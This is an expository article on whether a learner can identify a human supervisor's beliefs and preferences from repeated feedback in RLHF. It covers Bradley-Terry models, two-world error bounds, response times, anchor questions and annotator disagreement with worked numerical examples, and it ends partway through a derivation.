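# Identifiability of a supervisor's interpretation from repeated feedback

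## What it means to recover an interpretation from feedback

Developers train many AI systems partly on people's judgements of what those systems do. For example, someone picks the better of two chatbot answers, marks a single answer as acceptable, or shows a robot how to load a dishwasher. That person is the supervisor, and the program that adjusts to fit the judgements is the learner. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the learner fits a numerical model to people's preferences and then trains the AI system to score well on that model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as the statistical problem of estimating a hidden quantity, what people find good, from noisy records of what they picked.

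The learner sees only the supervisor's final response, such as a click or a number. To produce it, the supervisor looks at something (an answer, a video clip, a log of commands), forms a view of what happened, decides what question they are answering, applies their own reading of the instructions, weighs the result by what they care about, and turns the verdict into a response. The supervisor's interpretation is every part of this process except what they care about, and the feedback depends on both. An annotator who rejects a medical answer may dislike its advice, or may like the advice but wrongly believe that the dosage is out of date, and a learner should draw different lessons from those two rejections.

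"Interpretation" has no standard formal definition. Researchers usually study one part of the process that produces feedback, such as what an evaluator believes about events they could not see, or the planning biases of a person who demonstrates a task. A label also may not always reflect a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research into "non-attitudes", answers that people give without holding any opinion, and argues that many annotation responses are non-attitudes. Where this is true, a learner that tries to infer the preference behind a label will recover something the annotator constructed on the spot, influenced by wording and context.

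### Rewards, returns and imperfect choices

A reward function scores each step of behaviour. The return is the sum of those scores over a whole course of behaviour, usually with later steps discounted: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. In work on chatbots, the whole response often counts as one step, so the reward equals the return.

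People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so the learner needs a model of their errors. The usual model is Boltzmann-rational choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a form in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{return})$, where the return is the option's score. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the better option almost every time. For two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and only the difference in score matters. With $\beta = 1$, an option that scores one point higher is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is chosen 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities, so, as Liu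 and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

That gap is harmless because the ranking stays the same. It is more worrying that carelessness, represented by $\beta$, is the only thing between seeing and clicking that the model accounts for. If a supervisor misread the instructions or believed something false about the answer, the model treats them as having different values or being careless.

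### What unlimited feedback would show

The feedback law gives the probability of every possible response to each query a learner could put to the supervisor. Real feedback gives only frequencies, which differ from these probabilities because of sampling error. This error shrinks as the learner collects more labels of the same kind. A separate question is what the learner could work out if it knew the feedback law exactly.

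Econometricians began to separate these two questions in the 1940s. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) proposed reasoning as if we knew the probability distribution of the observations, which he called "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". If a question would remain unsettled even with that knowledge, the problem is one of identification.

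Koopmans's first example is a market. Each period yields one price and one quantity, at the point where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift unpredictably. A record of prices and quantities does not determine the slope of either line, however long the record is. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as "demand". Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake one. As long as the prankster keeps to the rules of the model (demand slopes down, supply slopes up), no statistical analysis will detect the fake.

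Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of observations under all conditions. For feedback, this means that they imply the same feedback law under all conditions. A quantity is identified when it has the same value in every explanation that the model permits and that is equivalent to the true one. A quantity that is identified under one set of assumptions may therefore not be identified under a weaker set.

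*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) describes exact knowledge of the distribution as shrinking the set of candidates either to a single point (point identification) or to a smaller set with several members (partial identification). More data of the same kind will not shrink that set further; only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data will. A learner faces an identification failure when the remaining candidates differ in something it needs to know.

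### A supervisor who approves 60% of answers

Suppose a supervisor approves 60% of the answers whose accuracy they cannot check. Suppose also that they never approve an answer they know to be wrong, and that their approval probability is $p = b \times a$, where $b$ is their belief that such an answer is accurate and $a$ is the chance that they approve an answer they know to be accurate. The belief $b$ is part of their interpretation, while $a$ reflects their standards, since an accurate answer can still be rude or far too long.

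A doubter with $b = 0.6$ who approves everything accurate ($a = 1$) approves 60% of the time. So does a stickler with $b = 0.75$ who rejects one accurate answer in five ($a = 0.8$). A developer would want to know which of them is giving the feedback, because the doubter needs sources attached to the answers, while the stickler objects to the answers themselves.

More labels make the learner's estimate of the approval rate more precise. With $n$ independent labels, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, which is 4.9 percentage points at 100 labels and 0.49 at 10,000. But the extra labels don't help distinguish the doubter from the stickler, because every possible sequence of labels is equally probable under both. Someone who initially thought the stickler twice as likely as the doubter will still think so after any number of labels.

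The labels identify the product $ab = 0.6$ but only partially identify the belief $b$. Since neither number can exceed 1, neither can be below 0.6, and every belief from 0.6 to 1 fits the labels if $a = 0.6/b$. More labels of this kind will not narrow that range.

Showing the supervisor answers they know to be accurate distinguishes the doubter from the stickler, because this sets $b$ to 1 and approval then depends on $a$ alone. The doubter approves 100% of these answers and the stickler approves 80%. A single rejection therefore rules out the doubter, and a stickler has about a 1.2% chance of approving twenty such answers in a row.

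This remedy has its own assumptions. The supervisor must hold answers they know to be accurate to the same standard as answers they merely believe to be accurate. They may not, since people may relax about style once somebody has vouched for the facts. The formula also assumed that the supervisor never approves inaccurate answers. If they approve them with probability $c$, the overall approval probability becomes $ba + (1-b)c$. An 80% approval rate on known-accurate answers is then not enough to determine the belief $b$, because a 60% approval rate on the unchecked answers fits both $b = 0.75$ with $c = 0$ and $b = 2/3$ with $c = 0.2$. To estimate $c$, the learner also needs a batch of answers that the supervisor knows to be inaccurate.

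Economists face the same problem when they infer motives from choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many proposers offer half, which experimenters read as a preference for fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, constructs six types of proposer from two sets of preferences (one selfish, one fair-minded) and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including at least one selfish type. Manski proposes asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities. The supervisor could likewise state how likely an unchecked answer is to be accurate, and an honest answer of 0.75 would point to the stickler.

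### When the learner assumes the tie away

A learner can also remove the tie by assuming that $a = 1$, meaning that supervisors approve whatever is accurate. Belief then equals the approval rate, so only one value fits and everything is identified within the learner's model.

If the supervisor is really the stickler, the estimate converges to 0.6 while the truth is 0.75. With 25 labels and an observed rate of 60%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.79 and still covers the truth. With 10,000 labels at the same rate, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61, so the additional data have made the learner confident of a wrong belief. This can happen under misspecification, when the learner uses a false model of the supervisor.

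The labels cannot reveal the error, because the false model and the true one both predict 60% approval. Other false models are easier to detect. A learner that assumed $a = 0.5$ could predict at most 50% approval, so a few hundred labels with 60% approval would be strong evidence against that assumption.

Misspecification is a different problem from identification failure. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) make this distinction in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for comparisons by pools of anonymous annotators. Even when every assumption is true and the distribution of labels is fully known, several explanations of that distribution can remain possible. In practice the two problems tend to occur together, because the easiest way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to add an assumption, which may be false.

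A learner that misinterprets feedback can behave badly even with perfect data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small decision problem where a learner that has minimised its loss on infinite data still learns the wrong reward function. The learned function matches, up to a constant, how useful each state is for reaching later reward, instead of the reward of the state itself. The resulting behaviour earns an average reward of −1 per step, while the best behaviour earns 0.75 when the problem's two parameters are set to $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$. A learner that picks its own queries may never settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds that a learner with a false model, acting on its current beliefs and learning from the results, can keep switching between actions indefinitely, and that infinite data does not remove the distortion.

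### The two-world bound

The tie between doubter and stickler is one case of a general limit. Suppose two worlds have the same feedback law, but the right answer to the learner's question is $x$ in one and $y$ in the other. Then any procedure that uses only the feedback errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

The proof is by induction. The procedure's first query depends only on its design and any internal randomness, so it has the same distribution in both worlds. Given the query, the response also has the same distribution, because the feedback laws agree. Each later query depends only on the design, the earlier exchanges and the internal randomness, so the same reasoning extends to the whole record, however long. The procedure's final answer therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. Let $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ be the probabilities that it answers $x$ and $y$. They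 add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most one half. In the world where that answer is correct, the procedure is wrong with probability at least one half.

The argument does not depend on the number of queries or on computing power. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove the bound for a system that tries to infer someone's preferred action from an archive of their life. They write that reliable declarations of preference, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible would avoid the bound. Saravanan and colleagues derive the same bound for any test that uses only anonymous two-way comparisons.

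The bound applies to worst-case error. A learner that always answers "doubter" is wrong about every stickler. A coin flip is wrong half the time about either type, and no learner has a lower worst-case error. If nine supervisors in ten are doubters, always answering "doubter" errs only 10% of the time on average, but that proportion has to be learned from a source other than these labels. When $k$ worlds are tied and each has a different right answer, any learner's error is at least $1 - 1/k$ in at least one of them. A learner that only has to predict the next approval loses nothing by failing to tell the two supervisors apart, since both approve 60% of the time.

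Ties like this are easy to construct, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) shows. Any distribution of observations $p(o)$ can be combined with any rule $q(z \mid o)$ that gives the probability of a hidden cause $z$ for each observation. The joint distribution $p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$ reproduces the distribution of observations exactly. Without restrictions on $q$, infinitely many hidden causes fit the observations, so any certainty a learner reaches about the supervisor's reasons depends on those restrictions.

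The problem is very different when the two feedback laws differ even slightly. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers labels that are pure noise except in a fraction $\alpha$ of situations, where they behave like a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. After $n$ queries, the lower bound on the learner's worst-case loss is proportional to $\exp(-n\alpha\kappa)$, with $\kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 0.67 after 100 queries and 0.02 after 1,000, whereas for $\varepsilon = 0$ it stays at 1 for every $n$. Gaikwad classifies this problem as misspecification, but when $\varepsilon > 0$ the obstacle disappears with more queries, which looks like sampling error.

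In the set-up, the label favours *the truly better action* with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other, and the better action also switches between the worlds. With two actions, these changes cancel, so a learner that sees only which action won would see identical frequencies in both worlds, and the two-world bound would apply. The exponential formula holds for a learner that sees the coin itself.

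### Asking again and asking something else

Repeating a query under the same conditions gives the learner a more precise estimate of one entry in the feedback law. If two explanations predict the same feedback for that query, repeating it can't distinguish them unless the learner records something new. The learner can also vary the query by changing something the supervisor responds to. This lets the learner estimate another entry, which distinguishes the explanations only if they disagree about it.

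In the market that Koopmans describes, the weather can provide the variation. If rainfall shifts the supply of a crop but has no direct effect on demand, the supply line moves along the demand line between wet and dry years. This identifies the demand line but not the supply line. If rainfall has no effect on supply either, including it does not help identify either line.

Varying only the topic partly identifies the supervisor's interpretation. Suppose the supervisor reviews unchecked answers on ten topics, with a different belief about each topic and the same chance $a$ throughout. That gives ten approval rates for eleven unknowns. The rates determine the ratios between beliefs, so the belief about a topic with 60% approval is three quarters of the belief about a topic with 80%. They don't determine the beliefs themselves, but they do narrow the possible values. An approval rate of 80%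 on any topic means that $a$ is at least 0.8, so the belief about the original topic is at most 0.75. An approval rate of 90% would lower that limit to two thirds and rule out the stickler, even if no answers were known to be accurate.

The supervisor's interpretation also stays undetermined for cases the learner never asks about. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that comparisons identify differences in reward only over the range of options that people compared. A reward model fitted to comparisons of short answers will still score a long one, but that score comes from the form of the model, and repeating the old comparisons will not test it.

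## One evaluator compares the same two answers many times

Suppose one evaluator compares the same two chatbot answers, A and B, many times and picks A in 70% of the trials. They can read both answers in full, the question never changes, and nobody else contributes data. Suppose also that the trials are independent, which they wouldn't be for a real person who remembers their last choice. The feedback law for this query is then a single number, 0.7. The learner is trying to infer whether the evaluator thinks A is better than B, and by how much.

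### What Bradley-Terry recovers

Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Setting this equal to 0.7 and solving gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85.$$

Adding the same constant to both scores preserves this difference, and no other change to them would fit the data. If scores $r$ and $r'$ imply the same win probability, then $r_A - r_B = r'_A - r'_B$, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. So $r_A - r'_A = r_B - r'_B$, which means the two sets of scores differ by the same amount for A, for B, and for any other answer that a chain of comparisons links to them.

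People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. These comparisons can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. Learners fix the constant by convention, for example by setting B's score to zero. Liu and colleagues recommend either using such a convention or reading the scores only as relative comparisons.

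The figure of 0.85 also depends on $\beta = 1$. Choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the score difference, so an evaluator with $\beta = 2$ and a difference of 0.42 would pick A just as often.

### A can win 70% of trials and be worse on average

Bradley-Terry is a random utility model. In these models, the evaluator feels a momentary difference $v$ between A and B on each trial, and picks A when $v$ is positive. The difference varies with mood and attention, and economists treat its average as the underlying preference. Bradley-Terry also assumes that $v$ is a fixed score difference plus noise from a logistic distribution, which has a bell-shaped curve.

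Without that assumption, $v$ could be $+1$ with probability 0.7 and $-3$ with probability 0.3. The evaluator still picks A 70% of the time, but the average difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so B is better on average. For example, A might be a breezy medical answer that the evaluator mildly prefers on most days, but when they read closely, they notice it leaves out a warning and strongly prefer B.

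This evaluator and a Bradley-Terry evaluator with a difference of $+0.85$ have the same feedback law for this query. The two-world bound therefore applies to any attempt to decide, from these choices alone, which answer is better on average.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general result, which they describe as well known to specialists: without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. A choice frequency fixes how much of the distribution of $v$ lies above zero, but not how far from zero it lies. If the 30% of trials that favour B have $v = -b$, the average is $0.7 - 0.3b$, which is positive for $b$ below about 2.33 and negative above it. (Their definition requires a distribution without gaps, but spreading a sliver of probability between the two values satisfies that and barely moves the average.)

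They also show that lopsided noise can arise naturally. Suppose a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's utility for an amount $m$ is $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is their appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the sure payment whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the lottery's expected utility, averaged over $\alpha$, is higher by about 0.05, because it is much higher than the sure payment's when $\alpha$ is high and never more than 1 lower.

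Choices do reveal the sign of the median of $v$, which is positive whenever A wins more than half the trials. A developer who wants the answer that the evaluator would endorse on most occasions therefore needs only the 70% figure, not the average. The average matters when a rare, serious fault should outweigh a frequent, small advantage, and a system trained to maximise expected reward will make that kind of trade. But averaging assumes that feelings on different occasions share one scale, which can't be confirmed from choices alone.

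Inconsistent choices may also come from an unresolved conflict between the evaluator's priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who holds several priorities, each with its own authority. When a trolley will hit either 1,000 people or the person's mother, two strong priorities conflict, and a forced answer may be arbitrary. A choice between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag may produce equally erratic answers because no priority favours either. Bradley-Terry represents both cases as noise around a small score difference.

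Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they can't decide. This adds a possible response to the feedback law, so it can distinguish evaluators whose forced choices look identical. In their simulations, the extra option also considerably reduced the number of queries needed to learn preferences accurately, even when a single "undecided" response covered both conflict and indifference.

### Weaker assumptions about the noise

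The learner can infer that A is better by assuming only that $v$ is symmetric around its average, which is weaker than the full logistic assumption. Half the probability then lies on each side of the average, so A wins more than half the trials exactly when the average is positive. This assumption excludes the evaluator with values of $+1$ and $-3$, but it doesn't determine the size of the average difference. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$, a 70% win rate implies an average difference of $0.52s$, but the choices don't determine $s$.

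Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, allows the noise to have any distribution, as long as it is the same for every pair of answers. The probability that one answer beats another is then a fixed, increasing function of their score difference. If the order of presentation has no effect, that function must equal 50% at a difference of zero, so a 70% win rate again means that A is better. An evaluator whose noise is specific to this pair, like the one who occasionally notices the missing warning, would violate the assumption.

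Under this assumption, comparing more answers to the same prompt constrains the scores in a way that repeating one comparison can't, because the score difference between answers A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. A learner could transform the score differences and adjust the noise shape to keep every win probability the same, but the differences would no longer add up unless the transformation multiplied them all by the same number. Kallus proves that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the scores up to such a multiplier and a constant for each prompt.

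Kallus aims to find the best policy (the rule by which a system chooses its answers) within a fixed distance of a reference model. The unknown multiplier does not affect this goal, because doubling every score leaves the best policy unchanged. The multiplier would matter to someone who wanted to weigh this evaluator's preferences against another person's.

### Fitting Bradley-Terry to data from some other process

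Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make no initial assumption that scores exist. They start from the records, each of which lists a prompt, a winner and a loser. From these they define the conditional preference distribution. For a given prompt and pair, it is

$$\omega(A \succ B) = \frac{P(\text{A wins, B loses})}{P(\text{A wins, B loses}) + P(\text{B wins, A loses})}.$$

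For the evaluator here it equals 0.7. Comparison data encode this distribution whatever process produced them.

A Bradley-Terry model can represent the distribution if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number $h$ such that the odds of A beating B equal $h_A/h_B$ for every pair A and B in the data. A single pair always meets this condition. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, $h_A = 7$ and $h_B = 3$ work. Repeating one comparison can therefore never provide evidence against Bradley-Terry, but adding a third answer can. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, and Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Any other rate would show that the model is false.

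Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data yields the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the conditional preference distribution. "Closest" means the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted scores depend partly on which questions the learner asked.

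For example, suppose the evaluator picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the learner asks about the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. Now suppose 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs. The closest model then puts A 0.68 above B, with C halfway between them. It predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, when C beats A 70% of the time. More data in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain of those scores.

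A perfect fit doesn't show that the scores are correct. Bradley-Terry exactly reproduces the choices of the evaluator whose average difference is $-0.2$, yet it scores A 0.85 higher. The fit recovers how often the evaluator picks A, but inferring how much better A is on average depends on the assumed noise.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as simple as judging which of two numbers is larger, and economists have found it in choices between gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use it to replace assumptions about the noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator picks A, $F_A(t)$ the share of A-choices that take at most $t$ seconds, and $F_B(t)$ the same share for B-choices. Choices and times together reveal a preference for A if

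$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If we multiply both sides by $1-p$, the inequality means that, for any deadline, the evaluator picks A before the deadline at least as often as B.

The argument needs two assumptions: a larger momentary difference produces a faster choice, and the relation between size and speed is the same whichever answer wins. Choices of A within $t$ seconds are then the trials in which $v$ exceeds some level $z$, and choices of B within $t$ seconds are those in which $v$ is below $-z$. So the criterion implies that $P(v > z) \ge P(v < -z)$ for every positive $z$. The average of $v$ equals

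$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(v > z) - P(v < -z)\big]\,dz,$$

and an integral of terms that are never negative can't be negative.

Suppose the evaluator with $v = +1$ or $-3$ takes $6/|v|$ seconds to make each choice, so A-choices take 6 seconds and B-choices take 2. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the evaluator chooses B in 30% of trials and A in none. With a deadline of 10 seconds, A leads by 70% to 30%. Neither answer leads at every deadline, so the criterion is inconclusive, whereas Bradley-Terry would rank A above B. If the evaluator instead had $v = +3$ in 70% of trials and $-1$ in the rest, A-choices would be faster. A would never fall behind, so the criterion would correctly reveal a preference for A.

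The learner should return no verdict for the first evaluator. A 2-second choice reflects a stronger feeling than a 6-second choice, but the learner has no information about how much stronger. If the feeling is three times as strong, the average difference is $-0.2$ and B is better. If it is only twice as strong, the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 2 = +0.1$ and A is better.

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) show in *Time is Knowledge* that choices alone identify one point of the distribution of $v$, the share below zero, while a learner who also knew the exact function from strength to speed could recover the entire distribution. Here, the learner would convert 6 seconds into $+1$ and 2 seconds into $-3$, and find the average of $-0.2$.

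Either assumption about speed could fail. An evaluator might click one answer faster for reasons unrelated to quality, such as its position on the screen. Benkert and colleagues propose repeating the test under every asymmetry the analyst considers plausible, and accepting a verdict only if it holds under all of them. Response times can also include reading time, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention as a difficulty for future work. For long chatbot answers, reading time could obscure the signal, though less so for an evaluator who has already seen the same two answers many times.

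Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the criterion always recovers the correct preference if the noise is symmetric, as the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes, and both speed assumptions hold. Benkert and colleagues report that, in one existing data set, the criterion revealed a preference in slightly more than 60% of the choices that people made inconsistently.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a related method on two data sets in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. The method predicts choices between options that a person hasn't yet compared. If someone reliably and quickly picks X over a reference option, but picks Y over the same reference slowly, they probably prefer X to Y. The exact rule combines speeds with choice frequencies. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, while standard methods that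 assume a particular form for both utility and noise predicted at most 60% and 59%. This is good evidence that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. It is weaker evidence for the criterion above, because the prediction method assumes symmetric noise. To predict choice frequencies, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed that noise has the same shape for every pair, and the advantage over standard methods disappeared.

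### Reward models that use response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train reward models on choices and times together. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward difference $\Delta$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ (pick A) or $-a$ (pick B). The model implies

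$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2a\Delta}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

The first formula is a Bradley-Terry model. In their main analysis the learner knows $a$, so choices alone identify $\Delta$, and response times only reduce sampling error.

The reduction grows as choices become more lopsided. With $a = 1$ and one pair repeated many times, their variance formulas imply that a learner using choices alone needs about 12% more trials if A wins 70% of the time, and about 34 times as many if A wins 99.8% of the time ($\Delta = 3$). When nearly every choice is the same, estimating the strength of the preference from choices depends on rare exceptions, whereas every trial supplies a response time. More generally, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.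 Their method also outperformed choice-only learning in synthetic and semi-synthetic experiments, including one on preferences between images.

If $a$ is unknown, the same formulas imply that response times can also resolve an identification failure. The barrier $a$ represents how much evidence the evaluator wants before deciding, and choices determine only the product $a\Delta$. A hasty evaluator with $a = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.42$ and a cautious one with $a = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.21$ both pick A 70% of the time, but their mean decision times are 0.94 and 3.8 in the model's units. The learner can therefore use response times to separate caution from strength of preference, provided that the drift-diffusion model is true and the learner can subtract reading time.

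Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger claim for response times. They want a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) to infer a new person's reward function from a few labelled comparisons, without retraining. They conclude that this is impossible with choices alone, even with unlimited data, and that response times restore identifiability. However, their theorem covers a single-layer transformer that averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear map to the result. The average is a nonlinear function of the person's preferences, so no linear map can decode it correctly for everyone. This is a limitation of the network, because under their assumption that people follow Bradley-Terry with scores linear in known features, a learner that fitted the model directly would recover a new person's reward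 differences from enough varied comparisons.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a much weaker assumption about time. It assumes only that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of comparisons, and the exact relation between speed and strength can remain unknown. The method first groups comparisons, for example by annotator, so that it never measures a slow reader against a fast one. It then ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. It also places a dummy item with a difference of zero at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes each chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

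In synthetic tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance using 61% to 83% of the data. Control runs with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the information in the times. Its test on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times to measure preference strength, so none of these results shows how well it works with real people's response times when they judge chatbot answers.

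Less data is needed because sampling error is smaller. Ranking preferences by strength can also help with identification, because it constrains the relative sizes of score differences without assuming logistic noise. But that requires several different pairs. An evaluator who only compares A with B provides just one score difference, so there is nothing to rank it against.

### Anchor questions about each answer

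A more direct way to learn about strength is to ask about each answer separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value of an answer varies from one judgement to the next according to a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, both of which can differ between answers. A then beats B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

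where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A 70% win rate fits means 0.74 apart with standard deviations of 1, and equally well means 7.4 apart with standard deviations of 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no comparison, for this pair or any other, so further comparisons can't reveal the scale.

Their remedy is to ask whether each answer clears a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$, such as "acceptable" and "good". If an answer clears them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

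$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it instead cleared the second 69% of the time, both would be about 2. Anchors thus resolve an identification failure that no number of comparisons could resolve. They also remove the free constant, because the thresholds fix the zero and the unit.

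Fang and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the method recovers both means and variances. On four real data sets in which annotators often disagreed, it also predicted preferences better than the alternatives and improved the chatbots trained with it. Existing data sets mostly lack anchor labels, so the researchers generated them by scoring answers with separate reward models or language-model judges and dividing the scores at two quantiles. The proof requires the anchors and the comparisons to reflect the same underlying values. In the experiments, the two came from different sources, so the results show that the extra labels help, but not that the estimated variances describe the annotators.

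Two thresholds are enough only because a normal distribution has two parameters. The evaluator who usually hardly minds A's missing warning but occasionally objects strongly has a skewed distribution, and a normal model could get the sign of the average wrong. More thresholds would reveal more of each answer's distribution, and with enough of them at known positions, the learner could calculate each answer's average value and subtract one from the other without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. The evaluator would have to keep the same standards for "acceptable" and "good" throughout, which is a substantial assumption about how people use rating scales.

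## Annotators disagree, and some are asked twice

Most preference data come from many people, each of whom judges a few pairs. Suppose 70% of a large pool of annotators choose answer A over answer B, and the learner doesn't know who gave which label. The people who chose B may usually prefer A but have wavered this time. They may instead be a minority who would choose B every time. Or many annotators may have had no preference and picked an answer because the form had no "no preference" option. A developer would average the labels in the first case, give different people different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

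Saravanan and colleagues model all three possibilities at once. Each annotator has a type $z$, which covers everything about them that lasts, including their values and how they understand the task. Each time they see the pair, they prefer A, prefer B or are undecided. Let $a(z)$ be the chance that they are undecided, and let their lean $m(z)$ be the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B. Three quantities then describe the population:

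- the average preference, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)]$
- lasting disagreement, $\tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(z))$
- indecision, $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)]$

When the form has only two buttons, the model assumes that undecided annotators click A or B with equal probability.

### Anonymous labels reveal only the average

An annotator of type $z$ clicks A with probability $\tfrac12(1 - a + m) + \tfrac12 a = \tfrac12(1+m)$. The average over annotators is $(1+\mu)/2$, so a 70% share for A means $\mu = 0.4$. If each label comes from a new, randomly drawn annotator, the labels are independent and $\mu$ determines the probability of every sequence of labels. Populations with the same $\mu$ therefore have the same feedback law, whatever their $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and the two-world bound applies to any attempt to tell them apart.

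| Annotators | Choose A | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers: each prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Lasting split: 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden indecision: each prefers A 40% of the time and is undecided 60% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 60% |

Anonymous labels do limit $\tau$ and $\alpha$. A person's lean can't exceed their chance of having a preference, so $|m| \le 1 - a$, and averaging gives $|\mu| \le 1 - \alpha$. Since $m^2 \le |m|$, averaging also gives $\mu^2 + \tau \le 1 - \alpha$. At a 70% share, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.6 and $\tau$ anything up to $0.84 - \alpha$.

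Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits occurs in some population. If all annotators are alike, $\tau$ is zero. If each annotator always prefers A, always prefers B or is always undecided, $\tau$ reaches its maximum. Mixing those two populations gives every value in between.

### What a second answer from the same person adds

Score a click on A as $+1$ and a click on B as $-1$, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one annotator's answers to the same query on two occasions. Assume that the two answers are independent once we know the annotator's type. For type $z$, the average of $Y_1Y_2$ is then $m(z)^2$, and across the population it is $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ gives

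$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \tau.$$

Momentary wavering drops out because it is independent between the two occasions. The answers vary together only because the same person gave both.

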